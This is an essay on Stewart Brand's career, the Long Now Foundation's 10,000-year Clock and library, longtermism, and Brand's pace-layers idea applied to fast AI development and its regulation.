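# Stewart Brand, long-term thinking and the future of AI

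## Stewart Brand's path from the Whole Earth Catalog to the Long Now Foundation

Stewart Brand (born 1938) is an American writer, editor and organiser. He founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books that became a bestseller around 1970. He later co-founded the WELL, an early online community; the Global Business Network, a consultancy; and the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in spans of 10,000 years and is building a clock meant to run that long. "I find things and I found things," he told Steve Rose (2026) in *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life*, an interview for the Guardian. He studied biology at Stanford and has never been an AI researcher, but since 1968 he has spent time with the people who built modern computing, usually filming or recording them. Much of what he now argues about the long term comes from what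 he saw among them.

### A catalogue of tools

The first Whole Earth Catalog (1968) carried the words "access to tools" on its cover, and Brand meant both nouns broadly. A tool could be a kerosene lamp, a beekeeping manual, a book on cybernetics or a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. To get in, an item had to be useful as a tool, relevant to independent education, cheap or very good, not already common knowledge, and easy to get by mail. "Access" meant that each entry gave a frank review, a price and an address to write to. Brand took the catalog's tone from the mail-order firm L.L.Bean. He recalled on Conversations with Tyler, in *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious* (2022), that its copywriters would describe a belt simply as a pretty good little belt for $2.25.

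According to Smithsonian Magazine, early readers included people setting up rural communes who wanted to know where to buy a windmill or get a computer. Brand also had a larger purpose. In his opening statement, he argued that power exercised from a distance by government, big business, schools and churches had reached the point where its defects hid its gains. He contrasted this with a "realm of intimate, personal power", in which individuals educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. He credited the catalog's origin to Buckminster Fuller, the designer of the geodesic dome, whose rule was to reshape the environment and leave human nature alone.

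That statement begins with Brand's best-known sentence, which in 1968 read "We are as gods and might as well get *used to* it." Most retellings misquote the first issue as saying "get good at it". Brand had changed the wording to that by the March 1969 supplement to the Whole Earth Catalog (1969), so that the sentence described a skill people have to learn rather than a situation they have to accept. He changed it again forty years later, in *We Are As Gods and Have to Get Good at It* (2009), where he explained that climate change had removed the choice, because humans were already altering the whole planet and now had to do it well.

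Readers have never agreed on how to interpret the line. History News Network notes that critics, then and now, have heard technocratic hubris in it. In Utne Reader's *We Are As Gods…*, one contributor first took it for humility and, after Brand came out for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, for cheerleading. Brand's changes to the wording give some support to both readings. He has never doubted that people hold godlike powers, but by 2009 he seems to have lost his confidence that casual use of them was safe.

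### Hackers and a cybernetician

In December 1968, soon after the first Catalog, Brand worked a camera for a demonstration by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco windows, hypertext links, video conferencing and a pointing device he called a mouse. He wanted computers to augment human intellect, while much AI research at the time aimed to build a machine that would do the thinking itself. Brand therefore saw the computer as a tool in the Catalog's sense.

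Four years later, Brand wrote *Spacewar* (1972), a Rolling Stone article about what young programmers did at night. For the article, he staged a tournament with free beer at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The contestants played a computer game in which players steer spaceships past a sun and shoot at each other. Steve Russell and some friends had written the game at MIT ten years earlier, mainly because they had a new computer with a screen and no good demonstration to run on it. During the day, the laboratory worked on speech recognition and on a robot hand that a computer guided by sight.

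Brand thought Spacewar was ahead of the official plans for computing. Most computer users handed in a batch of data and waited. Spacewar players used the machine in real time, rewrote the program when they wanted a new feature, and used it mostly to interact with one another. Brand found the same tendency at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Alan Kay was designing the Dynabook, a portable computer for children, about the size of the Catalog and meant to cost under $500. "The hackers made Spacewar, not the planners," Brand wrote, and he expected computing to follow the hackers' example once ordinary people had access to it.

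Brand was much less impressed by the machines' intelligence. The only intelligent thing they did well, he thought, was build elaborate models and answer questions that begin "What if". A computer given nonsense multiplies it, whereas a child can often make something of it. He worried about concentration. A few "brilliantly stupid computers" could wreak havoc, he wrote, and a host of modest ones serving many different purposes could repair it. His argument is about who has the machines and doesn't depend much on how intelligent they are.

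Gregory Bateson gave Brand reasons to distrust plans in general. Bateson was an anthropologist who had taken part in the meetings that founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. Brand read his *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* in the summer of 1972, sought him out, and printed their conversations next to the Spacewar article in *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974). Bateson complained that engineers in his own field draw a box with an input at one end and an output at the other. In life, the output changes the world and comes back as the next input, and the engineer is part of that circuit too. He argued that anyone who cuts the circuit to make the problem manageable discards what cybernetics was meant to study.

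Bateson's example was the South Downs, the chalk hills of southern England. In his boyhood, sheep and rabbits kept the turf about an inch high, and 30 or 40 plant species lived in it. When cars came, the sheep strayed onto the roads and fencing the hills cost too much, so the sheep were removed. Later, a deliberately spread virus killed off the rabbits. When Bateson went back, the grass was three feet high and consisted of about five species. Each step had solved somebody's problem, but nobody had intended the result. Bateson concluded that *sudden* changes leave only the most flexible species, the ones we call weeds, and he thought the same was true of human society. He told Brand that "to want control is the pathology", referring to the wish to steer all this from outside.

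Brand said in 2022 that Bateson had been his corrective to Fuller, who was too completely an engineer. The two halves of Brand's 1974 book are more closely related than their subjects suggest. One describes programmers who made something valuable that no one had planned, and the other describes sensible people who wrecked a hillside by pursuing narrow purposes. Brand wrote in the preface that both subjects undermine human pride in conscious purpose.

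### Free, expensive and online

In 1984 Brand organised the first Hackers Conference, where he said that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", but also that "information wants to be free", because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. People usually quote only the second half, which programmers took up as a slogan for free distribution. Brand was describing two economic pressures. The value of the right information to the person who needs it pushes the price up, while cheap copying pushes it towards zero. He repeated both halves in *The Media Lab* (1987) and added that the tension would not go away.

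The same two pressures appear in the dispute over whether AI developers should release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Training a leading model costs a great deal and copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so the developer has a strong reason to guard the weights and everyone else has a strong reason to want them released. Brand's two pressures don't cover the safety side of the dispute. A developer can't take back published weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away.

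A year after the conference, Brand co-founded the WELL (the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a set of discussion forums that subscribers reached by modem. He had watched the communes come and go. "They all failed," he said on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle* (2026), though he also called them highly educational. The WELL offered community without requiring people to live together on a farm. It also bore out a point he had made about Spacewar, that people would use computers above all to reach other people.

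Brand based *The Media Lab* on a stay at the MIT laboratory of that name, whose researchers were trying to make newspapers, television and computers respond to the individual user. They wanted the machine to adapt to the person, which went a step beyond Engelbart, whose users had to learn a demanding system. Brand also got to know the AI researchers around MIT, and he has said that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the rest of that circle are still his frame of reference. During this period he got to know Danny Hillis, a former student of Minsky's who was building computers out of thousands of simple processors working at once. Emails between Brand and Hillis in 1994 led to the 10,000-year Clock and the Long Now Foundation.

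### Scenarios, and leaning

In the late 1980s Brand, Peter Schwartz and others set up the Global Business Network to sell scenario planning to companies and governments. Schwartz had run similar work at the oil company Shell. The method starts from a decision, such as whether an electricity company should build a plant that will run for forty years. The planners list the forces that bear on the decision and set aside those that are fairly predictable. From the rest they pick the two that matter most and are hardest to foresee, which in this case might be the growth of demand and the strictness of carbon rules. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four possible worlds. The planners describe each world in a detailed, believable story, then ask how the decision would turn out in it and which early signs would show that it was developing. They don't try to say which world is most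 likely. The comparison shows the client whether a plan is risky because it does well in only one of them.

Brand told Rose in 2026 that it is harder to imagine how something might go well than how it might go badly, so the good scenarios need deliberate work. People can then watch for signs of the futures they want and "lean differentially toward them" in small steps, through many individuals and some institutions, an approach he called muddling forward. This differs from the usual advice of planners, who warn clients against falling for the story they like.

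Bateson would probably have liked the small steps. The weak spot, I'd guess most critics would say, is the word "they".

 People prefer different futures, and some have far more weight to lean with than others.

### The complaint about power

Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford, made the fullest version of that complaint in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He argues that in the 1960s the New Left pursued political struggle, while the commune-builders turned away from politics and put their hopes in changed minds and small-scale tools. Brand's publications and gatherings brought the commune-builders together with engineers, and later with executives. These groups came to talk about the computer as a symbol of personal liberation, but had little to say about who paid for the machines, who owned them, or whom the new communities left out. The People's Graphic Design Archive,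 in *Whole Earth Catalog; Fall 1969*, reproduces a related argument that the Catalog embraced mainstream America's technocratic ideals and faith in expertise rather than rejecting the mainstream.

Brand's early work supports Turner's view to a fair degree. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the research he admired in 1972, and he praised the agency for its enlightened management. A reader, Robert Seidman, wrote to Rolling Stone that the Pentagon was applying ARPA's AI research, or soon would, to an "Electronic Battlefield" in which programs sorted peasants from soldiers and called in air strikes. Brand printed the letter in the 1974 book but didn't answer it, and the next paragraph is about a researcher's collection of computer games. He also quoted Pam Hart, who ran a donated computer for community groups in San Francisco and said people wanted to know how computers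 are "used against them". Brand had heard the objection early, from people he liked, but he didn't pursue it.

John Markoff, a former New York Times technology reporter, wrote his 2022 biography, *Whole Earth: The Many Lives of Stewart Brand*, with Brand's cooperation, and it is friendlier to Brand than Turner's book. Markoff follows a restless man from one project to the next, while Turner traces the growth of an ideology. Both books can be right, since a person may change his mind several times while other people keep using his old slogans.

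Brand's own replies vary. In a conversation with Chris Anderson of TED, transcribed by The Singju Post, he defended the original choice by arguing that losing all the scientists and engineers for a week would be far worse than losing all the politicians, which would be a nuisance. Yet he said on Conversations with Tyler that the Catalog had led him into a "lazy libertarianism", which he got over by working for Jerry Brown, then governor of California. By 2009 he was arguing that only governments could run energy systems and outlaw coal. He conceded to Rose that an unmixed benefit is rare, but maintained that personal computers and the internet had done much more good than he and his friends had imagined.

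Brand's friend and collaborator, the musician Brian Eno, says in Film Platform's *We Are As Gods* (2022) that Brand is an "evangelical optimist", and that this may be quite dangerous. Brand did change his mind about government, which counters the charge that he has no use for politics but leaves open Turner's question about who holds power in computing. In a discussion of the technology industry on Conversations with Tyler, Brand named several founders he liked and then said he had no theory of Silicon Valley.

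## The case for long-term thinking and the 10,000-year Clock

When Danny Hillis was a child, most people's talk of the future went no further than the year 2000, and thirty years later it still didn't. "The future has been shrinking by one year per year for my entire life," he wrote in 1993, in a note that the Long Now Foundation's *The Clock and Library Projects* reprinted in 1998. He proposed a mechanical clock on the scale of Stonehenge that would tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo every millennium. He hoped it would get people to think beyond the year 2000.

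Hillis designed supercomputers, and many of his friends saw the idea as a mid-life crisis. John Brockman admitted to being one of them in *The Clock of the Long Now*, his 1998 interview with Brand. But Hillis recalls on Web of Stories that Brand told him he would need help and that they would have to make a foundation. They set it up in June 1996. Brian Eno gave it the phrase "the long now", meaning a present wide enough for people to feel responsible for what happens in it. Peter Schwartz, Brand's partner in the scenario business, suggested 10,000 years because farming and then towns began about that long ago, and the board wanted to look equally far ahead.

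### The argument

Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) is mostly about responsibility. Only a few of its chapters deal with the Clock and its companion library, as The Seattle Times' *Keeping Track Of Time* (1999) pointed out. At the start Brand asks how to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". His answer comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

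1. Technology, markets, elections and multitasking are shortening the span of time that people attend to.
2. The gravest problems, and some of the best projects, take longer than a career.
3. A striking enough object or institution can change people's sense of time.
4. A culture that wants to deal with those problems should therefore build such objects and institutions, until long responsibility feels normal.

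The project summary asserts the first premise without measuring anything, and says only that the trend "might" come from those causes. In a more interesting version, Brand told Brockman that when technology changes fast enough, nobody can say what the web will look like in ten months, let alone ten years, and people don't feel responsible for a future they can't foresee. The clients of his consultancy treated twenty years as the deep future, but he said that for a civilisation it is very soon.

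The second premise has the best support. In an essay for Time in April 2000, republished as the Long Now Foundation's *Taking the Long View*, Brand argued that climate, biodiversity and population only make sense over decades or centuries, while governments look to the next election and companies to the next quarter. His example was the cod fishery of the northwestern Atlantic. Fishing communities knew that the fish and the catch were shrinking, and scientists raised the alarm, but governments kept trying to protect fishermen's jobs until the fishery collapsed. This is a good example of a slow problem, but a slightly awkward one for Brand, because many people did see the collapse coming, and the obstacle was that acting on it would have put people out of work that year.

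Brand based the third premise on the photographs of the whole Earth from space. Apollo 8's astronauts took theirs in December 1968, the first Earth Day followed in April 1970, and he believed the pictures had started the ecology movement. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had already stirred up the American public in 1962, so he gave the photographs too much credit, but they did become the movement's emblem. The Clock is a different kind of icon because Hillis has hidden it in a remote mountain, whereas anyone could see the photographs in a magazine. He told Axel in a discussion for the art journal e-flux that he had deliberately made the Clock unphotographable. He is relying on rumour because he thinks stories last longer than anything else.

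Brand's book treats the Clock as "strictly notional", a thing to think with. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, Hillis wanted to build it because he thought a real monument would focus the discussion and give people a better story to tell.

### How the Clock keeps time

A mechanical clock that loses one second a day loses about 3.65 million seconds, or 42 days, over 10,000 years. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) gives the Clock's pendulum a design error of less than 0.8 seconds a day, which could still add up to as much as 34 days if the errors all run the same way.

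Even with a better pendulum, the Clock would drift from solar time, because the Earth is an imperfect timekeeper too. Its rotation is slowing, which lengthens the day by about 1.8 thousandths of a second each century. Over 10,000 years the average day is about 0.09 seconds longer than today's, and that adds up to 3.8 days. The designers can allow for this steady trend, but they can't predict how the climate will alter it. An ice age would pile mass near the poles and speed up the rotation, while melting icecaps would slow it down. Hillis and colleagues put the uncertainty at about ten parts per million, or 37 days either way. Even a perfect atomic clock sealed in the mountain could therefore be five weeks off solar time, so the Clock has to check its time against the sky.

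The Clock gets its power from the temperature difference between day and night. Air in a chamber expands when the sun heats it and shrinks after dark, and this movement winds a weight. Clouds don't matter much as long as days are warmer than nights. Visitors can also wind the Clock by turning a capstan, which lifts a 10,000-pound drive weight.

The weight keeps a pendulum swinging with a ten-second cycle. The mechanism advances one tick every thirty cycles, so the Clock's smallest unit of time is five minutes.

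Metal parts that touch for centuries while hardly moving can fuse, different metals can corrode each other, and oil evaporates or picks up grit. The Long Now Foundation says all the Clock's bearings are therefore ceramic, which doesn't rust and is hard enough to run without lubricant. The air in the shaft stays at about 55 degrees Fahrenheit, so the parts don't go through cycles of freezing and thawing.

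The Clock corrects itself at solar noon, when the sun is highest. A prism steers a beam of sunlight down the shaft to a sealed chamber of air. The air heats up, and its rising pressure moves a piston. If the mechanism is early or late, it adds or drops a single tick. It can do this only once a day, so correcting an error of one hour takes twelve sunny days. The pendulum should drift by no more than about one tick a year, so one clear noon a year is enough. If a volcanic eruption blocked the sun, the Clock could go uncorrected for over a century and still recover, provided it had drifted by less than twelve hours. Beyond that, it would return to the right time of day but might have gained or lost whole days on the calendar.

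The sun also doesn't reach its highest point exactly every 24 hours. Over a year, solar noon comes up to about a quarter of an hour earlier or later than noon on a steady clock, because the Earth's axis is tilted and its orbit isn't a circle. This pattern itself shifts over the centuries. Hillis's team calculated it for all 10,000 years and stored it in the shape of a cam, a solid piece of metal that turns about once a year while a follower rides on its surface. The cam also allows for the expected slowing of the Earth's rotation.

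To save energy, the dials move only when somebody winds them. A visitor turns a wheel until the display catches up with the time the mechanism has been keeping. The winding also rings ten bells in an order that a mechanical computer generates. Ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 orders, enough for one a day for about 9,935 years.

### What exists in 2026

In January 2026, Brand described the Clock to Sean Carroll, a physicist who hosts the Mindscape podcast. He got most of the mechanism right, including the expanding air, the ceramic surfaces and the ray of light at noon. But he said "it's been built", while the Long Now Foundation describes it as still being assembled. He also said it was 300 feet high. The foundation says the shaft is 500 feet, though he may have meant only the machinery.

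A third difference, which matters more, is how long the Clock can run without people. Brand said it would keep ticking for at least 10,000 years, and the 2011 paper likewise describes it running unattended for up to 10,000 years. The foundation now says sunlight can keep the pendulum going for 500 years without human help. If the lower figure is right, people would have to intervene about twenty times to keep the Clock running for 10,000 years.

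Hillis's team finished an eight-foot prototype of the Clock in 1999, which is now in London's Science Museum. The foundation bought a mountain site in Nevada the same year. Tweney reports in *How to Make a Clock Run for 10,000 Years* that nobody started on a full-sized version until Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, put in money. Bezos contributed $42 million, and the Clock went to West Texas instead, near his rocket company's spaceport. On the 10,000 Year Clock website, he says he supports the project because humans can now create "civilization-scale problems" as well as wonders.

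Work on the Clock in Texas began in 2010, according to PBS's *This $42 Million-Dollar Timekeeping Device Runs for 10 Millennia*. The builders finished boring the shaft in 2011, and a robot with a stone-cutting saw then spent nearly two years carving a spiral staircase into its wall. The builders had installed the drive weight, winder and main gears by 2018, and the bells first rang in 2022. Brand expects the public to be able to visit within about ten years.

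Preserving the Clock may be harder than engineering it. Hillis thinks the real problem is people, who scrap what they find unimportant and sooner or later destroy what has become a symbol. Douglas Carlston, a founding board member, warned in the 1990s that an institution to look after the Clock might be harder to design than the Clock itself. Brand's model is the Ise shrine in Japan, which its keepers have rebuilt every 20 years for more than a thousand years, so that each generation has to learn how to build it.

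A younger work in Norway runs on a similar principle. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes the yearly ceremony of *Future Library*, for which the artist Katie Paterson collects manuscripts that nobody may read until 2114. In 2026 the novelists Amitav Ghosh and Tommy Orange each handed over a cardboard box in a forest clearing outside Oslo. Ghosh addressed his manuscript to his grandson, who will be 89 in 2114. Apart from a locked drawer with an alarm, the project depends entirely on people turning up each year.

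### The library

Hillis felt that a clock covered only half of the subject, because it deals with steady, predictable time. He asked Brand what could represent the kind of time that evolves, and Brand immediately suggested a library.

Brand was already worried about a digital dark age, a period that later historians would find blank because its records had become unreadable. Stone tablets last for thousands of years and acid-free paper for a few hundred, but magnetic tape starts to deteriorate after five years, as Cornwell noted in a Times Higher Education feature on the project. Even a perfectly preserved disk is useless without a drive that fits it and a program that can read the file. Long Now held a conference on the problem, "Managing Digital Continuity", at the Getty Center in Los Angeles in February 1998.

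One way to preserve digital files is to keep copying them into new formats indefinitely. The Rosetta Project, Long Now's archive of human languages, instead uses a nickel disk three inches across, etched with about 13,000 pages covering more than 1,500 languages. The pages are tiny pictures of text, so a reader needs a microscope but no software. The same passages appear in many of the languages, so a future scholar could use a known language to decipher a lost one, as scholars did with the original Rosetta Stone.

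The Manual for Civilization, which is lower-tech still, is a collection of about 3,500 books that people would want if they had to sustain or rebuild a civilisation. It is kept at the Interval, the foundation's bar in San Francisco. It looks like a descendant of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, intended for survivors of a collapse instead of people living on communes.

The early plans for the library were more ambitious and included support for scientific studies lasting centuries and a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences. Such a record would address Brand's question more directly than a disk of languages does, because later generations could use it to check what officials had promised. The digital dark age has been patchy so far. Cheap storage and mass copying have saved a great deal, but the copying needs continued funding.

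### A different argument for the far future

Like Brand, some philosophers in the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, argue that the distant future deserves more attention. They came by a very different route to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong form of this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near the best overall is also near the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

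The argument depends on how many people may live in the future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The expected population is an average of the possible populations, weighted by their probability, so even modest odds that humanity spreads through space or creates digital minds raise it enormously.

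If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸), multiplying that by the expected number of future lives gives a million lives saved in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as a rough ceiling on how much near-term good a given sum can buy. If bednets save a life for a few thousand dollars, saving a million lives costs several billion. The extinction project would do more expected good for the money at any lower price, though its effect on the risk is far too small to measure. Greaves and Tarsney argue more generally in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that any cut in existential risk, however tiny, has enormous expected value.

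Most of what people do today has no lasting effect, however large the future is, so longtermists look for changes that last. Extinction is permanent, and survival usually lasts too. Artificial superintelligence is the other main candidate in the institute's summary, since whoever guides its development might shape everything that follows. Many longtermists also think it could cause extinction, so they rank AI risk near the top for both reasons.

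Brand offers no such list. He wants people to acquire a habit, and someone who restores a river or endows a school for the next two centuries has done what he asks, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere. This makes his case much less demanding, and it doesn't depend on guesses about populations in space. But a donor with a million dollars can't use it to decide where to give the money.

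Brand also thinks the danger is smaller. He told Carroll that a global civilisation has no backup, but he is "pretty sure it's extra resilient" because its parts differ so much that one can fail while the others carry on and learn from it. He compared this to the extinction of the passenger pigeon, which alerted Theodore Roosevelt and others in time to save the bison. Earlier civilisations didn't know about the ones that had collapsed before them. In *Elements of a Durable Civilization*, Brand (2024) had already listed artificial intelligence among the worries that people inflate into an "existential threat", alongside climate change, nuclear war and the Y2K computer bug. He wrote that most of these are serious, but that declaring any of them will *certainly* end civilisation is an exaggeration that poisons public discussion.

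Longtermists can accept nearly all of that, because they need to show only a small probability of catastrophe and Brand is criticising people who claim certainty. His historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. When regional civilisations died, others survived because no single disaster could reach them all, and a worldwide civilisation has lost some of that protection. He does have a point that people who think constantly about the end may neglect the ordinary work of keeping things going, and a probability estimate doesn't capture that neglect.

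Some longtermists have moved slightly closer to Brand. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, rejects the idea that the long-run future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it could be. It argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and shares of resources for a very long time. On that view, the quality of institutions matters as well as the odds of survival, though the paper's reason for caring about that quality is still its expected effect.

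### Does a monument change anything?

Hillis told Discover's *Time Machine* that many people think the Clock is nonsense and a waste of time. The philosopher Graeme Forbes makes a more careful objection in The Conversation's *Why a 10,000 year clock is being built under a mountain*. He supports thinking in decades and centuries, but argues that when people think in millennia, they lose hold of the things that make anything matter to them, such as a life plan or a country. He expects paralysis, because on a scale of 10,000 years there seems little reason to worry about railways or pensions.

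Brand had answered this in 1998, when he told Brockman that people who got comfortable thinking about 10,000 years from now would probably do other things too, like putting more money into schools. He wanted the 10,000-year span to get people to think further ahead in ordinary life. The two men may not be far apart in practice, since Brand's own examples, the cod and the climate, play out over decades or a few centuries. They disagree about psychology, and both are relying on hunches.

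The best testimony for the Clock comes from Hillis, who told Axel that global warming was abstract to him until he had to allow for melting icecaps in the design. He also changed his mind about nuclear waste, and now thinks people should store it where their descendants can get at it, because it may be valuable to them. It isn't surprising that decades of building the Clock affected Hillis, but nobody knows yet how an afternoon's visit will affect other people.

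Some people already plan for such spans without a monument. In *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, an account of a camping trip with Long Now members, the anthropologist Ialenti mentions the 32 months he spent in Finland among nuclear waste experts. They were forecasting glaciations and earthquakes tens of thousands of years ahead to assess whether a repository they had to build would hold. That suggests making long-term thinking part of people's jobs is a more ordinary way to make it automatic.

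The sharpest objections, several of which Ialenti collects, concern Bezos. In 2012 the eco-philosopher Michelle Bastian called the Clock a distraction from the other clock Bezos was building, which drives one-click orders and rushed warehouse shifts. In 2018 Anna Wiener saw the Clock as luxury art handed to a generation that was also inheriting a ravaged environment, and in 2020 the political scientist David Karpf wrote in Wired that it was art "for and by the ultra-rich".

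When Ialenti raised the subject at the campfire, Long Now's members were mostly unconcerned. They called the Clock theatre, or a mirror, and said that critics who used it to argue about inheritance and privilege were showing that it worked. That is a poor defence, because it means no reaction could count against the Clock. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling had raised a similar problem at a Long Now conference in 2000. He asked the builders whether they had considered "the victory condition", according to Brand's email (Sterling, *Bruce Sterling's sharp warning 8 years later*).

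Ialenti's own reply is better, noting that the film *The Smurfs 2* had a budget of $105 million and that people still find cathedrals and pyramids inspiring even though the privileged paid for them. This mostly answers the charge of extravagance, but it doesn't answer Bastian's complaint. She was comparing the Clock with Amazon, which sets the pace of a working day for far more people than will ever climb the mountain.

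## Pace layers, precaution and maintenance as ways to handle fast technology

Brand was writing about things that change at different speeds before the foundation behind the Clock existed. His book *How Buildings Learn* (1994) starts from an idea of the English architect Frank Duffy, who argued in the early 1970s that a building is several layers with different lifespans. Duffy estimated that in a commercial building the shell lasts about 50 years and services such as wiring and plumbing about 15. Tenants move the interior walls every five to seven years and the furniture as often as every month.

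Brand expanded Duffy's four layers to six. From slowest to fastest, they are the site, structure, skin (the outside surface), services, space plan and "stuff". According to *Pace layers*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, he wanted builders to let these layers "slip" past one another instead of fixing them rigidly together. If a builder sets pipes that will wear out in 15 years in a concrete floor that should last 50, someone will eventually have to drill into the floor to replace them.

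### From buildings to civilisations

In December 1996, after a conversation with Brian Eno, Brand sketched a similar diagram for a whole society. He showed the sketch at a talk with the forecaster Paul Saffo, Saffo and Brand (2015), in *Pace Layers Thinking*, and explained that Eno had got him to change the top layer from "Art" to "Fashion" and "Government" to "Governance". The finished diagram appeared in *The Clock of the Long Now*. Brand published a lightly edited version of that chapter as an essay in 2018, now available as Long Now's *Pace Layers*. It describes six layers, from fastest to slowest:

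- **Fashion**, which includes art, is where people try things out, mostly with no lasting result.
- **Commerce** picks up some of those experiments, sells them, and passes part of the money on to new infrastructure.
- **Infrastructure** covers roads, sewers and communications, and Brand adds education and science. It pays back too slowly for ordinary investors, so governments guarantee the bonds or grant a monopoly.
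- **Governance** includes charities and campaign groups as well as the state.
- **Culture** moves at the pace of language and religion.
- **Nature** is the slowest and most powerful. A drought that lasted three hundred years wiped out the Akkadian empire, which had lasted one hundred.

Brand sums up how the layers work together as "Fast learns, slow remembers." When a shock comes, people in the fast layers respond first and try many things, most of which fail without doing much harm. This lets the slower layers carry on as before. The few experiments that keep working gradually become law or custom, which limits what people in the fast layers can do next.

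Brand took the mechanism from ecologists, and his main example is a conifer forest. A needle changes within a year, a tree's crown over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the forest over a thousand years. The crown limits what the needle can do, and the forest limits the stand. New traits still spread, because individual trees compete.

A layer does damage when it forces its speed on another. If governments let commerce push nature at a commercial pace, they end up with ruined fisheries, like the Atlantic cod fishery. Brand blames the French and Russian revolutions on sudden changes in governance. Soviet planners imposed five-year plans on commerce and art while ignoring culture and nature, and he thinks they lost both public support and new ideas as a result.

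Brand saw a gap in speed as healthy in itself. He wrote that nobody has to deplore technology for changing quickly while governments change slowly, because "that's their job". He was also reassuring about the Singularity, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which technology produces minds that surpass humans and events become unpredictable. He wrote in the Long Now essay that such disruption "can usually be isolated and absorbed".

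His evidence for that "usually" is thin. He reasons that all civilisations suffer shocks and that the ones still standing are those that absorbed them. That is true, but it counts only the survivors, so we can't infer much from it about the odds next time. His forest example also allows for exceptions, since fire, disease or people can occasionally upset the whole system, down to the biome.

### Four models in seven weeks

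Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That July, the European Union had postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At its autumn pace, Google would release about thirty more models before the first of those dates.

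Pace layers give a reason not to panic about this, since a company should move faster than a legislature. They also suggest that whether the law still constrains anybody matters more than whether it is slow. But a supporter of the postponement could use the diagram to argue that legislators were right to take their time over rules for something that changes monthly, while a critic could use it to argue that commerce had pushed governance aside. Brand offers no measure of a safe speed that would settle the matter, and no rule for slowing a layer down.

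When someone asked Brand about his pace layers diagram in 2015, he called it "a data free document". In *Pace Layers*, Bruce Sterling calls it unscientific, unfalsifiable and "basically a form of Californian mysticism", but says he uses it all the time because the results are plausible.

Sterling also reverses two of Brand's layers. Brand has infrastructure changing faster than governance, but Sterling thinks pipelines and power systems outlast the politicians who nominally control them. He believes this was Silicon Valley's great insight, and the reason companies there build without asking permission first. The order matters for AI because, if Brand is right, governments are the slower layer beneath the data centres and can set limits on them, whereas if Sterling is right, governments have to work around a big enough network of data centres.

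In *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support*, the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) presents a diagram that divides AI into fourteen layers. Prompts change in days. Models and chips change more slowly, followed by organisations, governance and universities. At the bottom are data centres, energy and the stock of human-written text. Breunig links much of the public backlash against AI to investors forcing the lower layers to speed up. He says data centres would normally take decades from proposal to completion, but companies now finish them in years, faster than the institutions around them can adjust. Decades seems too long for a data centre, though not for the power lines and plants that supply it. His explanation is testable, because it implies that opposition should be strongest where building has sped up most, but he offers no data on this.

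*We Should Slow Down* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis but doesn't use the diagram. It argues that rapid change will strain already fragile social infrastructure, and that competition and the need to pay off debts are pushing the two leading companies to continue.

A more serious challenge to Brand comes from his own foundation's journal. In *Attention is All You Need*, deepfates (2026) argues that AI won't percolate through society as earlier technologies did, because it speaks human languages and can navigate bureaucracies, and that its arrival therefore "accelerates all the pace layers at once". If so, Brand's shock absorber may fail, since it depends on the slow layers staying steady while people in the fast ones adjust. "All" is probably an exaggeration, because a legislature still has to agree on a law that an AI can draft in a minute, and forests grow no faster than before.

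On The Ezra Klein Show in April 2026, Brand said that AI introduces new pace layers. He said computers think much faster than brains because they don't depend on chemistry, which leaves humans feeling like redwood trees trying to communicate with a hummingbird. In his comparison, the bird may live in the redwood, but the tree can't pay much attention to who is in its branches or how fast they're moving.

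The comparison puts people at the slow end of the scale, which has the power in Brand's original account. A redwood has some power over a hummingbird because the bird lives in it, but the tree limits the bird only by standing there. People who want to limit an AI have to act deliberately, which requires noticing what the AI is doing.

### Closing the gap, or keeping it

Governance researchers call the gap between technology and oversight the pacing problem. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) connect it with a dilemma Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, changing it has become very expensive. They argue that AI developers have moved on several generations before anyone formally identifies a fault.

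They propose making oversight as fast as deployment. Automated checks would stop the release of a model that breached any critical safety requirement, however well it scored on everything else. Brand wants governance to stay slower than commerce, but the two proposals could be compatible if legislators set the requirements slowly and software applied them quickly. Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that human reviewers who face fast, opaque output get tired and start approving everything, which would be a problem for any scheme that relies on human review.

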